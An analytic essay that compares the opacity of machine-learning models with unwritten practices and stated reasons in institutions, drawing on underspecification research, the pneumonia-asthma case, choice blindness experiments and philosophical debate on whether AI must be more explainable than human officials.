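Developers usually measure success with a loss function during training and with held-out cases afterwards. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that these measures can leave much about a model undetermined. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. Which of these models the developers get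 may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed. This number fixes the chance elements of training, such as the weights' starting values.

Suppose a model scores kidney risk as *a* × *R* + *b* × *N*. *R* is 1 if a patient's blood results are getting worse, *N* is 1 if a doctor ordered a blood test at night, and each is otherwise 0. In the old records, *R* and *N* always match because doctors order night tests only for patients who are getting worse. Any two weights that add up to 0.8 therefore produce the same scores on those records. One training run might end with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0, and another with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.8, and no test on those records could distinguish the two models. If the hospital starts testing everybody at night, a stable patient will score 0 on the first model and 0.8 on the second.

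D'Amour and colleagues found a less extreme version of this in a real system for predicting acute kidney injury, using the records of 703,782 patients from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from blood creatinine levels. Staff usually measure creatinine in the morning as part of a large set of tests, but they often order extra, smaller sets at other hours for patients who need closer watching. The timing of a test therefore carries information about how worried the staff are.

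The researchers trained fifteen versions of the model, three designs with five random seeds each, and all scored between 34.6 and 36.6 on the standard measure. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that had no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The scores fell and varied more widely. Two versions that differed only in their seed also changed their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times. In a preliminary test, a version trained without the time of day did equally well on the standard measure, so the models did not need that information to score as well as they did. How much each model relied on the hospital staff's routine depended partly on chance.

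The same thing happened with social stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, a language model with 340 million weights, that differed only in their random seeds. They then trained each copy further in 20 separate runs to rate how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They also tested, for many professions, whether each model rated a sentence like "a doctor is walking" closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and compared the results with the share of women in each job. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across models and had little to do with accuracy on the original task, so the training objective neither required the stereotype nor ruled it out.

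Later models show the same pattern. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), six training runs of a speech recogniser differed only in their seeds. Their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other on held-out recordings from a familiar collection, but up to 8.57 points apart on a different collection. With a larger model and three seeds, the spreads were 0.06 and 2.66 points. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that this kind of variation means researchers need more evidence to say that one medical imaging model beats another.

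Very large models may depend less on chance. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that language models trained from different seeds give to the next piece of text. The models became more alike early in training and then diverged. Later, only the larger ones became more alike again. The models also agreed more on common words than on rare ones. These findings are consistent with the premise that the code and the objective do not settle a model's outputs. If the seed matters less, the training data determine more of what the code and the objective leave open.

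Language models also receive instructions in ordinary words, which can be as incomplete as any regulation. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) reports on models that wrote programs from incomplete task descriptions. On one set of tasks, between 50% and 73% of these descriptions, depending on the model and the test, led to ten programs that all behaved alike. The models also often missed the intended meaning. Ten caseworkers applying a vague regulation would probably disagree, which might alert a supervisor to the gap, but comparing ten programs that behave alike would not reveal that their description was incomplete.

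Learned preferences, like office habits, can also be small but consistent. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found that an applicant's Spanish-language ability shifted the acceptance rate of Gemma 3 12B, a Google language model, by 0.7 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on how the researchers' software phrased the applications. The direction of the shift stayed the same across three sets of phrasings, as it did for all nine traits in that test.

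### The pneumonia records

In the best-known example, a program learned a rule that reflected a hospital's practice, though nobody had given it a description of that practice. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a large research project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit patients at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. A less accurate program produced rules that people could read, and one of them was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

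Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a true pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. One of the project's datasets recorded 46 facts about each patient, drawn from their history, examination, laboratory tests and chest X-ray. These did not include the treatment that followed, so the extra care affected the data only through who survived.

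Some invented numbers show how dangerous the rule could be. Suppose 20% of asthma patients with pneumonia would die if treated at home, intensive care cuts this to 5%, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die, which is close to the real figure in that dataset. The records would then show asthma patients dying at less than half the general rate, so a model trained on those records would put them among the safest to treat at home. If doctors followed the model and sent them home, 200 of every 1,000 asthma patients would die instead of 50.

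The practice gave asthma patients more care, but the learned rule would have given them less. A new doctor would have learned the practice itself by watching colleagues. The program learned one of the practice's effects, and acting on its predictions would have ended the practice that made them accurate. The case is therefore good evidence that unwritten habits can shape learned components, but not that the two play the same role.

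It is also unclear whether the practice was unwritten. Caruana and colleagues write only that asthma patients "usually" went to intensive care, while the Nautilus article *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* calls this hospital policy. Caruana's 2017 lecture slides add that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which is a habit of patients rather than hospitals. The program would have learned the same rule in each case, because the data contained neither the policy nor the habits.

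D'Amour and colleagues cite the pneumonia study as an example of a problem other than underspecification. Any model that predicted those records as well as possible had to use the asthma pattern, whatever its random seed. The parallel with institutions is closer here than in the kidney study. Lipsky traces officials' routines to their working conditions, so he would expect similar offices under similar pressure to develop similar routines, much as models trained on the pneumonia records with different seeds would learn the same rule. Accident may also influence which habits an office develops, but nobody can restart an office under the same conditions to check.

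The researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma problem in the neural networks, but they held the networks back because they worried about similar patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment, so a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. They chose logistic regression instead, a simpler method that gives each fact its own weight. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight from negative to zero or positive.

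Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a more accurate model that people could still read. The model gives each fact a risk score from a graph, adds scores for a few pairs of facts, and turns the total into a probability. The asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, they believe that the neural network of the 1990s had also learned about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the readable rules of the 1990s included neither.

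Other graphs seemed to reflect how staff tested patients and kept records. Risk was lower for patients who had no result for one blood test, probably because doctors seldom ordered it for people who looked healthy. No patient had a recorded heart rate between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever entered the data considered that range normal and entered 0. Risk also jumped at about age 86. Doctors may treat people over 85 differently, perhaps without realising it, but Caruana and colleagues warn that the jump could equally be an artefact of the model. The graphs show correlations, and finding out whether a practice explains them takes further investigation.

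### People who can notice, teach and refuse

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023) that machine learning does much the same job as a bureaucracy's files and standard categories, because both sort people and so help determine how others treat them. They also argue that the workings of algorithms are much less visible, and that this affects outcomes over time. People can knowingly conform to a category or organise against it only if they know about it. When they do either, officials may change the category.

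American credit is an example. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged people by characteristics such as race, sex or marital status, and marked off poor, mostly Black neighbourhoods as bad risks. Anyone who looked at the maps could see this practice, known as redlining. Individual credit scores were harder to contest, and machine learning made them even harder to contest by using weak signals, such as the average battery level of a borrower's phone.

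Redlining is a poor example of unwritten practice because it was recorded on maps. A loan officer who quietly discouraged certain applicants would have left them nothing to look at, and the legal services clients who missed their appointments had no official category to object to. Farrell and Fourcade make a good case that learned classifications are less visible than a bureaucracy's official ones, but they do not show that these classifications are less visible to outsiders than the bureaucracy's unwritten habits.

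An unwritten practice lasts only as long as staff follow it, and any of them may notice it, object to it or stop. Newcomers have to learn it from colleagues and may change it in the process. Lipsky describes officials who resist instructions they think illegitimate, and they could resist a colleague's habit for the same reason. Staff don't always notice a practice changing, however. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers gradually came to accept damage to the shuttle's seals without noticing how far their standards had shifted. A model's weights, by contrast, stay the same until somebody changes them or retrains the model, and every copy of the model has the same weights. Developers do train language models to decline some requests, but the learned components produce those refusals, and nothing in the model corresponds to an employee who refuses to follow a practice.

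List (2021) makes this difference more precise in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, observing that people are often the members of a group agent, such as a court or a firm, but typically only cause an AI system to exist and run. A group's attitudes and actions depend on those of its members, so they cannot change unless something changes in the members. An AI system's designers could all change their minds or leave without altering it. The practice of sending asthma patients to intensive care would end if every doctor stopped doing it, but the asthma weight would still have been negative even if everyone who had worked on the pneumonia project had disowned its data.

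List's distinction also raises a problem for the causal claim. If a practice is just what the doctors do, it cannot cause what they do, because a pattern does not cause its own instances. The most likely answer is that a practice includes expectations as well as acts. A new doctor sends an asthma patient to intensive care because colleagues have shown that this is what one does, and their expectation comes before the new doctor's decision. Practices then affect outcomes by giving people reasons to act, whereas a weight does so through multiplication.

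List does not think this difference ruins the comparison, though he draws the comparison in an argument about responsibility. He suggests that a group agent is a special case of an AI system, one that runs on people instead of electronics. In his view, an agent is anything that represents how things are, has goals and acts on both, whatever it is made of. By the same reasoning, a habit in an institution and a weight in a model could play the same role in producing a decision, though what they are made of still affects how they respond to change.

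### When the rules change

One part of the causal claim still holds despite these objections. As with the two benefits offices, many of the outcomes cannot be predicted from the manual or the code alone.

The claim fails if it means that habits and weights behave alike once circumstances change. If a hospital issues a new guideline on asthma, its doctors may follow it, argue about it or find a way round it. The Veterans Administration's doctors moved their patients to the new programme within months. The Russell Sage Foundation, which publishes Lipsky's book, notes that managers have also found ways over the years to bring front-line work closer to their agencies' goals. A model with fixed weights, by contrast, will go on giving asthma patients the old score until somebody corrects it, and that score will become less accurate as their treatment changes. Correcting the logistic regression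 meant changing one number, but nobody knew how many other patterns needed correcting in the neural networks of the 1990s.

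## The argument that human decisions are just as opaque

Some philosophers think the equal opacity argument undermines many of the demands for transparent AI. They argue that human decisions are as opaque as algorithmic ones, so algorithms should not face stricter demands. For example, the researchers did not use the pneumonia networks on patients because nobody could list the patterns the networks had learned. Yet hospitals let doctors treat patients, even though nobody can list all the patterns in a doctor's judgement either.

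### What the argument assumes

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, base an influential version of this argument on four premises: people cannot report the mental processes that produce their decisions; the public nevertheless accepts the reasons they give as good enough; AI systems can supply reasons of the same kind; and the transparency a decision needs depends on what is at stake, not on who or what makes it. If all four are true, people who demand to see inside an algorithm are holding it to a higher standard than they hold a judge or a loan officer.

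Proponents of this argument quote a researcher who says that much human decision-making depends on the first few seconds, so a well-groomed loan applicant has a better chance than a dishevelled one. They also cite a review of research on courts, which found that prejudicial media coverage affects judges and jurors similarly. A sentencing judge may state how much weight each factor deserved, but the mental process that settled those weights remains obscure. Judges also sometimes choose the fair outcome first and then search the precedents for support, so even a judge who knows the real reason for a decision may publish a different one.

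The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes a related argument in *Black Boxes, or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2021) against critics who say that neural networks, unlike human minds, are inscrutable. Buckner argues that people often give reasons that did not cause their actions, and that the critics are comparing machines with a flattering picture of human thought. Adams (2023), in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, quotes Buckner on the "disconnect between human rationalizations and the factors that actually caused the actions". Buckner's conclusion is about whether networks resemble minds, and the further premises about reasons and stakes are needed to draw a conclusion about what regulators should demand.

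Zerilli and colleagues explain why reasons are enough by using a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. We can explain a thing's behaviour by its physics, by its design, or by treating it as an agent with beliefs and desires, which Dennett calls the intentional stance. If Mary stays at home on Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she is saving for a house. A record of her brain activity would not help them. Official decisions concern different matters, but Zerilli notes in a later paper that officials also generally explain their decisions in terms of everyday beliefs and desires.

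Software can offer something similar by varying a model's inputs and recording how the output changes. A driver might learn, for instance, that the cheapest insurance was available to anyone who did no more than 10% of their driving at night. Internet Policy Review's *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability* makes the same point about law, arguing that the quality of the justifying reasons is what matters, since a person's motivation stays hidden anyway.

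Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, and for high-stakes decisions such as parole they want regular independent review whether a person or a machine decides. They object to proposals like that of a House of Lords committee, which in 2018 called it unacceptable to deploy AI with a substantial effect on people's lives unless it could fully explain its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues do allow that regulators could probably justify holding AI to a stricter standard than people if it became much more accurate and less discriminatory than they are.

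They also consider the objection that one algorithm can govern millions of people. They answer that a national supreme court does too, and that wider reach only raises the stakes. This answer concedes much of the objection, because it implies that a scoring model used in 300 towns would face stricter demands than one town's clerks.

The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, quotes researchers who conclude that people "delude" themselves into thinking they understand human decision-makers, and that holding more accurate algorithms to stricter standards than people may harm social welfare. The magazine adds that this argument would first require evidence, in each field, that the algorithms are more accurate.

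### Reasons for a choice nobody made

An experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005 supports the premise about people. They showed 120 volunteers 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Some volunteers had two seconds to look, some had five, and some had as long as they liked. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times per volunteer, the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

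Volunteers noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they later said they had suspected. In the other cases they explained a choice they had not made, and these explanations were about as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. One volunteer mentioned liking earrings, although the woman in the photograph they had originally chosen wore none. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. Most of the volunteers who had noticed nothing also said, before they learned of the trick, that they would notice such a swap.

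When a volunteer does not notice that the faces were swapped, their explanation cannot be an accurate report of why they chose the face in front of them, because they chose the other one. People can therefore give sincere and fluent reasons without access to a cause, and a listener cannot identify these reasons by their tone. This does not show that the reasons people give for their real choices are false. Somebody who says they liked a smile may be right, and the experiment did not independently measure what had attracted them.

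A snap judgement about faces is also very different from an official decision. The volunteers had nothing at stake, no expertise and no notes. A judge writes reasons while the evidence is still at hand, and the losing side has a strong incentive to find mistakes in them. The experiment is more relevant to the benefits clerk, who deals with hundreds of similar claims and may have to explain one of them months later. If an auditor mistakenly asked why the clerk had flagged a claim that the clerk had passed, the clerk might well give a confident answer. The file would still show the claimant's dates and earnings, but not which of them the clerk had focused on.

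### When reasons are not enough

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard that requires more transparency from algorithms than from people, even though people cannot describe how their brains work. Their first argument starts with Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max that crashed and killed 189 people. A faulty sensor had misreported the aircraft's angle, so an automatic stability system pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the aircraft was climbing and "decided" to lower the nose. This explanation would not help anyone prevent the next crash, because many different designs could have produced the same "belief". Engineers needed to know that this design relied heavily on a single sensor.

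People sometimes need explanations of this kind too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than a wish to insult people would. But engineers can often examine an algorithm's design, whereas neuroscientists cannot yet trace most beliefs and intentions to the wiring of a brain. Engineers can also change the design, so people bear more responsibility for what algorithms do than for what other people do. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that regulators should ask more of algorithms by default, though other considerations, such as losing a powerful but opaque tool, might outweigh this. They mention privacy as another possible reason for a double standard, since people, unlike machines, have a right not to have their minds inspected.

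The aircraft is an awkward example for machine learning because people wrote the stability system's rules. An investigator could read them and find that the system relied on one sensor, which is seldom possible with a neural network's weights. Investigators also sometimes look beyond people's stated reasons. After the Challenger disaster, Vaughan examined the workings of NASA's reviews and telephone conferences, which are the closest thing an institution has to a design.

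The second argument concerns systems whose reasons nobody can state at all. Günther and Kasirzadeh imagine a network that looks for dogs in pictures of 1,200 pixels and relies on a feature such as

x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅

where each *x* is the colour value of one pixel. The arithmetic is easy: doubling x₁ multiplies the feature by 128, and doubling x₂ divides it by 8. But the formula does not correspond to any belief that a person could put into words, such as that dogs have four legs. A researcher might discover that turning the second pixel blue would change the answer for one picture, yet the same change might make no difference to the next. Dennett allows talk of beliefs only where it helps to predict behaviour, so the intentional stance does not apply here. Another program might offer an approximate explanation in ordinary words, but nobody could check that it matched what the network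 had computed. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that only explanations of the design remain for such systems, and that a double standard is therefore unavoidable.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. If officials must give intelligible reasons and a network cannot, the network fails the standard that already applies to people, so regulators can reject it without a stricter one. The argument works better against the premise that AI systems can supply the same kind of reasons as people, though it is weaker when the inputs mean something on their own. The scoring office's network may combine income and dates in a way that nobody can name, but an official can still rerun the model with a steadier income and tell the trader whether the score would have been lower.

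### Unfamiliar prejudices

Zerilli and colleagues think bias doesn't justify a double standard either. They call a bias intrinsic if it lies in a system's structure and rules, or comes from inputs that permanently change them. Racial prejudice in people is often intrinsic, because emotion sustains it and contrary evidence may not dislodge it. They regard most algorithmic bias as a problem with the data, which is easier to fix. If a passport system rejects photographs of Asian applicants because it classifies their eyes as closed, its developers can add more Asian faces to the training data.

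This seems inconsistent with how training works. A prejudice learned from data becomes part of the network's weights, so it is intrinsic by their own definition. It may still be easier to correct than a person's prejudice, because developers can retrain a model on different examples once they have found the prejudice.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the equal opacity argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people, and the second is that, if so, nobody should ask it to be more transparent. He attacks only the second. He argues that the hidden processes behind human decisions evolved slowly and vary little from person to person, so people go on being racist in predictable ways. AI systems change quickly and come from many different datasets, designs and goals. They may discriminate in ways that nobody has seen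 before, and plausible explanations would help conceal this. Hill's most extreme example is the fear, which he takes from writers such as Nick Bostrom, that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips, something no human official would decide to do, however obscure their motives.

Hill thinks the relevant difference between humans and AI systems is how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are. He would be just as wary of a new kind of human who varied as much as AI systems do.

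Some of the evidence on learned components supports him. The kidney models, for example, had different weaknesses that the standard test did not reveal. Lenders have also used a phone's average battery level to judge borrowers, which few loan officers would have thought to ask about. But institutions are less uniform than the brains of the people in them, and one office's suspicion of market traders might not exist in any other town.

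Hill also worries about harmful decisions, and looking inside a model is only one way to find them. The Department for Work and Pensions found disparities in its advances model by comparing referrals across groups, which doesn't require understanding the model's weights. But this method misses groups that nobody has thought to compare, which is where Hill expects trouble.

### From minds to institutions

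Adams points out that doctors absorb social norms as they gain expertise, so someone else who studies those norms may be able to explain a decision that the doctor cannot. Adams thinks AI decisions cannot be explained this way, because nothing reliably ties a model's calculations to norms that people have reflected on and accepted. Uwe Peters, on whom Adams draws, adds in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (2022) that people who give reasons often then try to live up to them.

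The pneumonia records are a partial counterexample to Adams. The hospitals' treatment of asthma patients explained both the program's strange rule and the doctors' decisions, so researchers found the reason for a model's output in its social surroundings. But they knew to look there only because they could read the rule.

The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure takes the institutional reply further. Maclure says the equal opacity argument has an "atomistic bias" because it compares a single brain with a neural network and overlooks how much human reasoning depends on other people and on procedures. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Da Silva, 2023) sets out this position in order to criticise it. Maclure draws on John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires those who exercise political power to justify it with reasons that citizens with different religions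 and philosophies could accept. One judge may be biased or unable to explain a hunch, but court proceedings, appeals and administrative review can compensate for this. Maclure sees nothing comparable for opaque AI, because researchers cannot translate a segment of code into a justification in ordinary language. Maclure therefore thinks an organisation should have to show that it can explain and justify any algorithmic decision that affects people's wellbeing, rights or opportunities.

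Zerilli and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply. They noted that a losing party often needs permission to appeal, and that appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible and review a judge's discretion only within narrow limits.

Zerilli and colleagues also doubt that group discussion guarantees good reasons. In a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, people at a photocopier were more willing to give up their turn to someone who said "because I have to make copies" than to someone who gave no reason, although everybody at a photocopier has to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues admit that a photocopier queue is not a public committee. The evidence is further weakened because the empty reason made no difference when the person had many pages to copy.

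Proponents of this argument are more persuasive when they question whether a group of people should be compared with a single model. If a panel of judges is more transparent than one model, it is also more transparent than one judge, so the advantage comes from working as a group rather than from being human. An institution can subject a model to review, just as it can a clerk, as happens under the rules for the British advances model.

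### Grounds for permitting a tool

Da Silva agrees with Maclure that legitimacy depends on institutions, but thinks institutions can provide it even for medical AI that nobody can explain. If public reason required an account of how a tool reaches each decision, much of medicine would fail that requirement, since doctors have long prescribed lithium and paracetamol without knowing precisely how they work. If public reason requires only good reasons for permitting the tool, regulators can give those without explaining its mechanism.

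A new medical tool usually passes several checks before doctors use it on patients. An ethics board reviews the research, trials test the tool in stages, and a regulator assesses whether it is safe and effective. A public health system may then weigh its costs, and professional guidelines tell doctors when to use it. Each check produces reasons that other people can examine. Da Silva concedes that some AI tools escape these checks and that regulators often accept weak evidence. He wants stricter review before approval and regular outside audits afterwards, and he limits his defence to tools with fairly low risks.

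Da Silva imagines a tool that has met high standards for a long time and with varied groups of patients, and whose advice leads to better health than the average doctor's. An auditor then estimates how much each input contributed to the tool's recommendations and gets a bizarre result. Da Silva would investigate but keep the tool on the market. He adds that explanations can do harm, citing a 2021 study which suggests that they make healthcare staff more likely to follow inaccurate AI advice.

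The pneumonia case shows how much depends on the type of trial. A network that had learned the asthma pattern would have passed a test on the hospitals' old records. A trial in which doctors acted on its advice could have revealed the problem, but perhaps only after asthma patients had died. Without such trials, or some way to read what the model had learned, a regulator might have approved the network because of its excellent results on old records, though those results didn't measure whether its advice was safe to follow.

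A good reason to permit a tool is also of little help to someone with a complaint. Suppose the scoring office sends 700 claims to review and investigators find fraud in 140 of them, whereas the clerks used to find it in 70 out of 700. The office has a good public reason to use the model. The other 560 claimants can read that reason, but they won't learn from it why the model picked their claims. Unlike patients, who can often decline a treatment, claimants cannot decline a fraud review.

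Two recent papers look for reasons that would apply to an individual case without examining how the model works. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, argue that an algorithm should help people understand why its decision is correct, and that this does more for fairness, trust and the ability to contest decisions than transparency does. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) gives people a larger role, recommending that justifications generally not come from a machine. It also recommends that they come after the decision, cover both the outcome and the process, and show that the decision was right, whatever actually produced it.

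On this approach, an official would look at a flagged claim afresh and either find good grounds for a review or drop it. But an official who starts from the model's flag might find reasons to support it, just as people in choice blindness studies can readily give reasons for a choice they did not make.

### An idealised picture of organisations

How well such a review works depends on how organisations behave in practice, which two Polish scholars debated in 2026. Dariusz Jemielniak argued that AI systematically erodes rationality in organisations. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, identifies four mechanisms in his article: systems optimise a proxy, a measurable substitute for what a decision is meant to track; staff defer to the output; the system strips away context; and the organisation stops questioning its own premises, because an AI system cannot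 assess whether the problem is framed correctly.

Przegalinska accepts that all this happens, but objects that Jemielniak measures AI against an idealised picture of human judgement. Organisations failed to question their assumptions long before they had AI. In 1978, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön described how organisations respond to errors by changing their behaviour but not the norms behind it. Przegalinska also cites Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster. Hierarchy, performance targets and office politics already distort the judgement that AI is supposed to damage, so critics should compare AI with organisations as they are. She adds that algorithms can sometimes make an organisation more reflective, because they make the patterns in its decisions visible and easier to compare.

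Przegalinska also criticises Jemielniak's use of failures to support a general conclusion. One of his cases is a healthcare algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical need. The proxy was inaccurate because healthcare use differed by race for reasons other than need. She takes the case to show that developers should choose better proxies and check for bias, not that algorithms have no place in allocating care.

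The same caution applies to her own examples. The Challenger disaster is enough to refute the idea that human organisations reliably question themselves, but it cannot show how often they fail to, or whether AI makes them better or worse at questioning themselves. She says the evidence is mixed on whether people and algorithms together do better than people alone.

Her realistic baseline is right for a manager deciding whether to replace clerks with a model. It is less suited to deciding what claimants may fairly demand, since an office's poor record does not lower what it owes them. The equal opacity argument has the same weakness. If the reasons people give for their decisions are as unreliable as Zerilli and colleagues say, equal treatment could mean asking more of the clerks instead of less of the model.

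### Correction without transparency

Maclure's reply does not defeat the equal opacity argument outright, because appeal and review mostly do not let people follow how officials reach their decisions. An appeal court cannot examine the trial judge's mind, so it compares the judge's stated reasons with the law and the evidence. If the reasons fall short, it replaces the decision or sends the case back.

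In *House v The King* (1936), the High Court of Australia held that an appeal court may overturn a discretionary decision if the result is plainly unjust on the facts, even when nobody can discover where the judge went wrong. Zerilli and colleagues cite the case for the limits on appeals.

On the whole, institutional checks do more to make decisions correctable than to make them transparent, though they do reveal some things. Hearings leave transcripts, and files record who decided what and when, so an outsider can follow a case from one office to the next. Vaughan used NASA's paperwork to reconstruct years of decisions about the shuttle's seals. But each person's reasoning remains hidden, and the published reasons may not describe it.

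The possibility of appeal gives people no automatic advantage over models, because a reviewer can overturn a score as well as a hunch. The advantage goes to whichever decision has a reviewer with the time, evidence and authority to disagree. Appeals also deal with one case at a time. Every self-employed claimant in the clerks' town could appeal and win without learning that the office sends self-employed people to review three times as often as everyone else. Someone would have to count the cases to discover that, and the count would be the same in both towns.

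## Whether stated reasons reveal or govern what is done

A stated reason can misdescribe one decision and still shape later ones. Suppose a clerk in the benefits office tells a trader that a claim went to fraud review because two of its dates did not match. The clerk is reporting a cause, and the report is false if the real cause was the trader's occupation. The clerk is also making a commitment, because anyone who hears the reason can expect the clerk to review other claims with mismatched dates and to pass traders whose dates agree. The choice blindness experiment is evidence only about whether such reports are accurate, not about whether people later act in line with the reasons they gave.

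### Reasons as commitments

Uwe Peters replies to the equal opacity argument by appealing to the way stated reasons govern later conduct. In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, he draws on what philosophers call mindshaping, the idea that when people describe their own beliefs or reasons, they partly commit themselves to living up to the description. Suppose a recruiter says that she rejected an applicant for lack of experience, and that afternoon hires someone with no more of it. Her colleagues will criticise her for being inconsistent, rather than just conclude that experience sometimes matters to her and sometimes doesn't. People learn to avoid such criticism by acting on the reasons they have given, so a reason that played no part in the first decision may become a cause of later ones.

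Peters finds support in later choice blindness studies. Volunteers who had been fooled into defending a face they had not picked kept choosing that face when researchers showed them the same pairs again. A team led by Strandberg asked people to rate a policy statement, then falsely told some of them that they had taken the opposite side. Many did not notice and argued for the view they had not held. The change in attitude was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons.

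These results show that people stick to a choice or an opinion, but not that they stick to a reason. A volunteer who praised a woman's earrings might pick her again without caring about earrings on anyone else. Peters argues indirectly that stated reasons are usually a fair guide to conduct, since people criticise those who don't act on their stated reasons but seldom have cause to. In an office, though, criticism may be rare because nobody is in a position to make it. If a clerk blames dates in one letter and a missing receipt in the next, neither claimant will complain of inconsistency, because each sees only one letter. Peters expects commitments to work best where colleagues check one another, as in medicine and the courts. He claims only that human decisions are sometimes more transparent than those of AI systems.

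Peters has in mind AI systems in which one program makes the decision and a second explains it. LIME, a well-known example of the second kind, varies a case slightly and fits a simple formula to the first program's responses. Peters imagines a program that predicts reoffending from ethnicity while its explainer, misled by correlations in the records, names age as the reason. The explanation will stay false until a programmer notices, because the explainer cannot alter the program it describes. A probation officer who made the same mistake about their own reasons could start basing decisions on age. Peters adds that if the two programs were connected so that the simple explanation dictated the decisions, the complicated program would be redundant.

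The officer could also keep judging by ethnicity while citing age. Peters grants that people fall short of their commitments, and he knows of no study that has measured whose explanations better predict later decisions. His argument gives a reason to expect that people's do, but doesn't establish by how much. It also identifies a danger in explanations that sound human. A patient trusts a doctor's reasons partly because doctors can be expected to stand by them, and a program that imitates the wording may attract the same trust without that basis.

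### Precedent and published policy

An institution's stated reasons can bind people who did not give them. When an appeal court explains why a contract was void, lower courts must apply that reason to similar contracts, even if their judges disagree with it. The reason still binds them after the judge who gave it has left the court. It binds them less strongly when the members of a panel reach the same verdict for incompatible reasons, because later courts may not know which reason to follow.

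Published policy can bind an institution in a similar way. In *R (Lumba) v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011), the UK Supreme Court held that a department must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and may not apply a secret policy that conflicts with it. The Home Office's published policy favoured releasing foreign nationals who had finished their prison sentences and were awaiting deportation, but from April 2006 officials secretly applied a different policy and detained nearly all of them. The claimants won but received only £1 each, because the department could lawfully have detained them under the published policy.

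The court could hold the department to its published policy, even though for more than two years that policy had not governed what officials did. In this respect the policy was much like the official structures that Meyer and Rowan found detached from daily work. An institution's stated reasons bind it when somebody discovers what it does in practice, compares that with the stated reasons and has the power to object.

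Courts occasionally also test whether a stated reason was the actual reason for a decision. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered the government's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The commerce secretary said the answers would help to enforce voting rights, but the evidence showed that he had wanted the question from the start and had looked for a department to request it. The court found his reason contrived and refused to accept it. Judges usually take an agency's reasons at face value, but the case shows that they may reject a plausible justification if it misstates why the agency acted.

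Peters's argument therefore extends to institutions, although his recruiter regulates herself, whereas courts, auditors and successors regulate an office. The contrast with AI is also smaller, because an office that uses a model can bind itself too. The scoring office could publish a promise that self-employment will not raise a claimant's score, test the model every month and retrain it when it fails the test. That commitment would belong to the people who run the office. Peters does not consider such combinations, since he compares only one person with one AI system.

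### Whether a model has reasons to give

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) makes the more basic objection that explanation tools do not supply reasons at all. Peters, by contrast, thinks that an AI system's reasons lack a power that human reasons have. Graff names Zerilli among those who think the tools do supply reasons, and also criticizes Baum and colleagues (2022), who argue in *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* that people who make decisions based on an AI system's advice often need its reasons to be responsible for those decisions.

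Most philosophers hold either a causal or an interpretative view of what it is to explain an action by the agent's reasons, and Graff argues that neither fits AI systems. On causal views, a reason is a state that moves the agent to act, and the agent must also take something to count in favour of acting. A fraud model has states that produce its scores, but it is unclear how any of them could amount to regarding mismatched dates as a good ground for a review. On interpretative views, a reason shows why the decision seemed favourable to the decision-maker. Whoever offers the reason must be able to answer further questions about why it matters, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns. The clerk can explain that mismatched dates often conceal unreported work and that the office is trying to prevent overpayments, but a tool that attributes 0.2 of a score to the dates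 cannot provide any further explanation.

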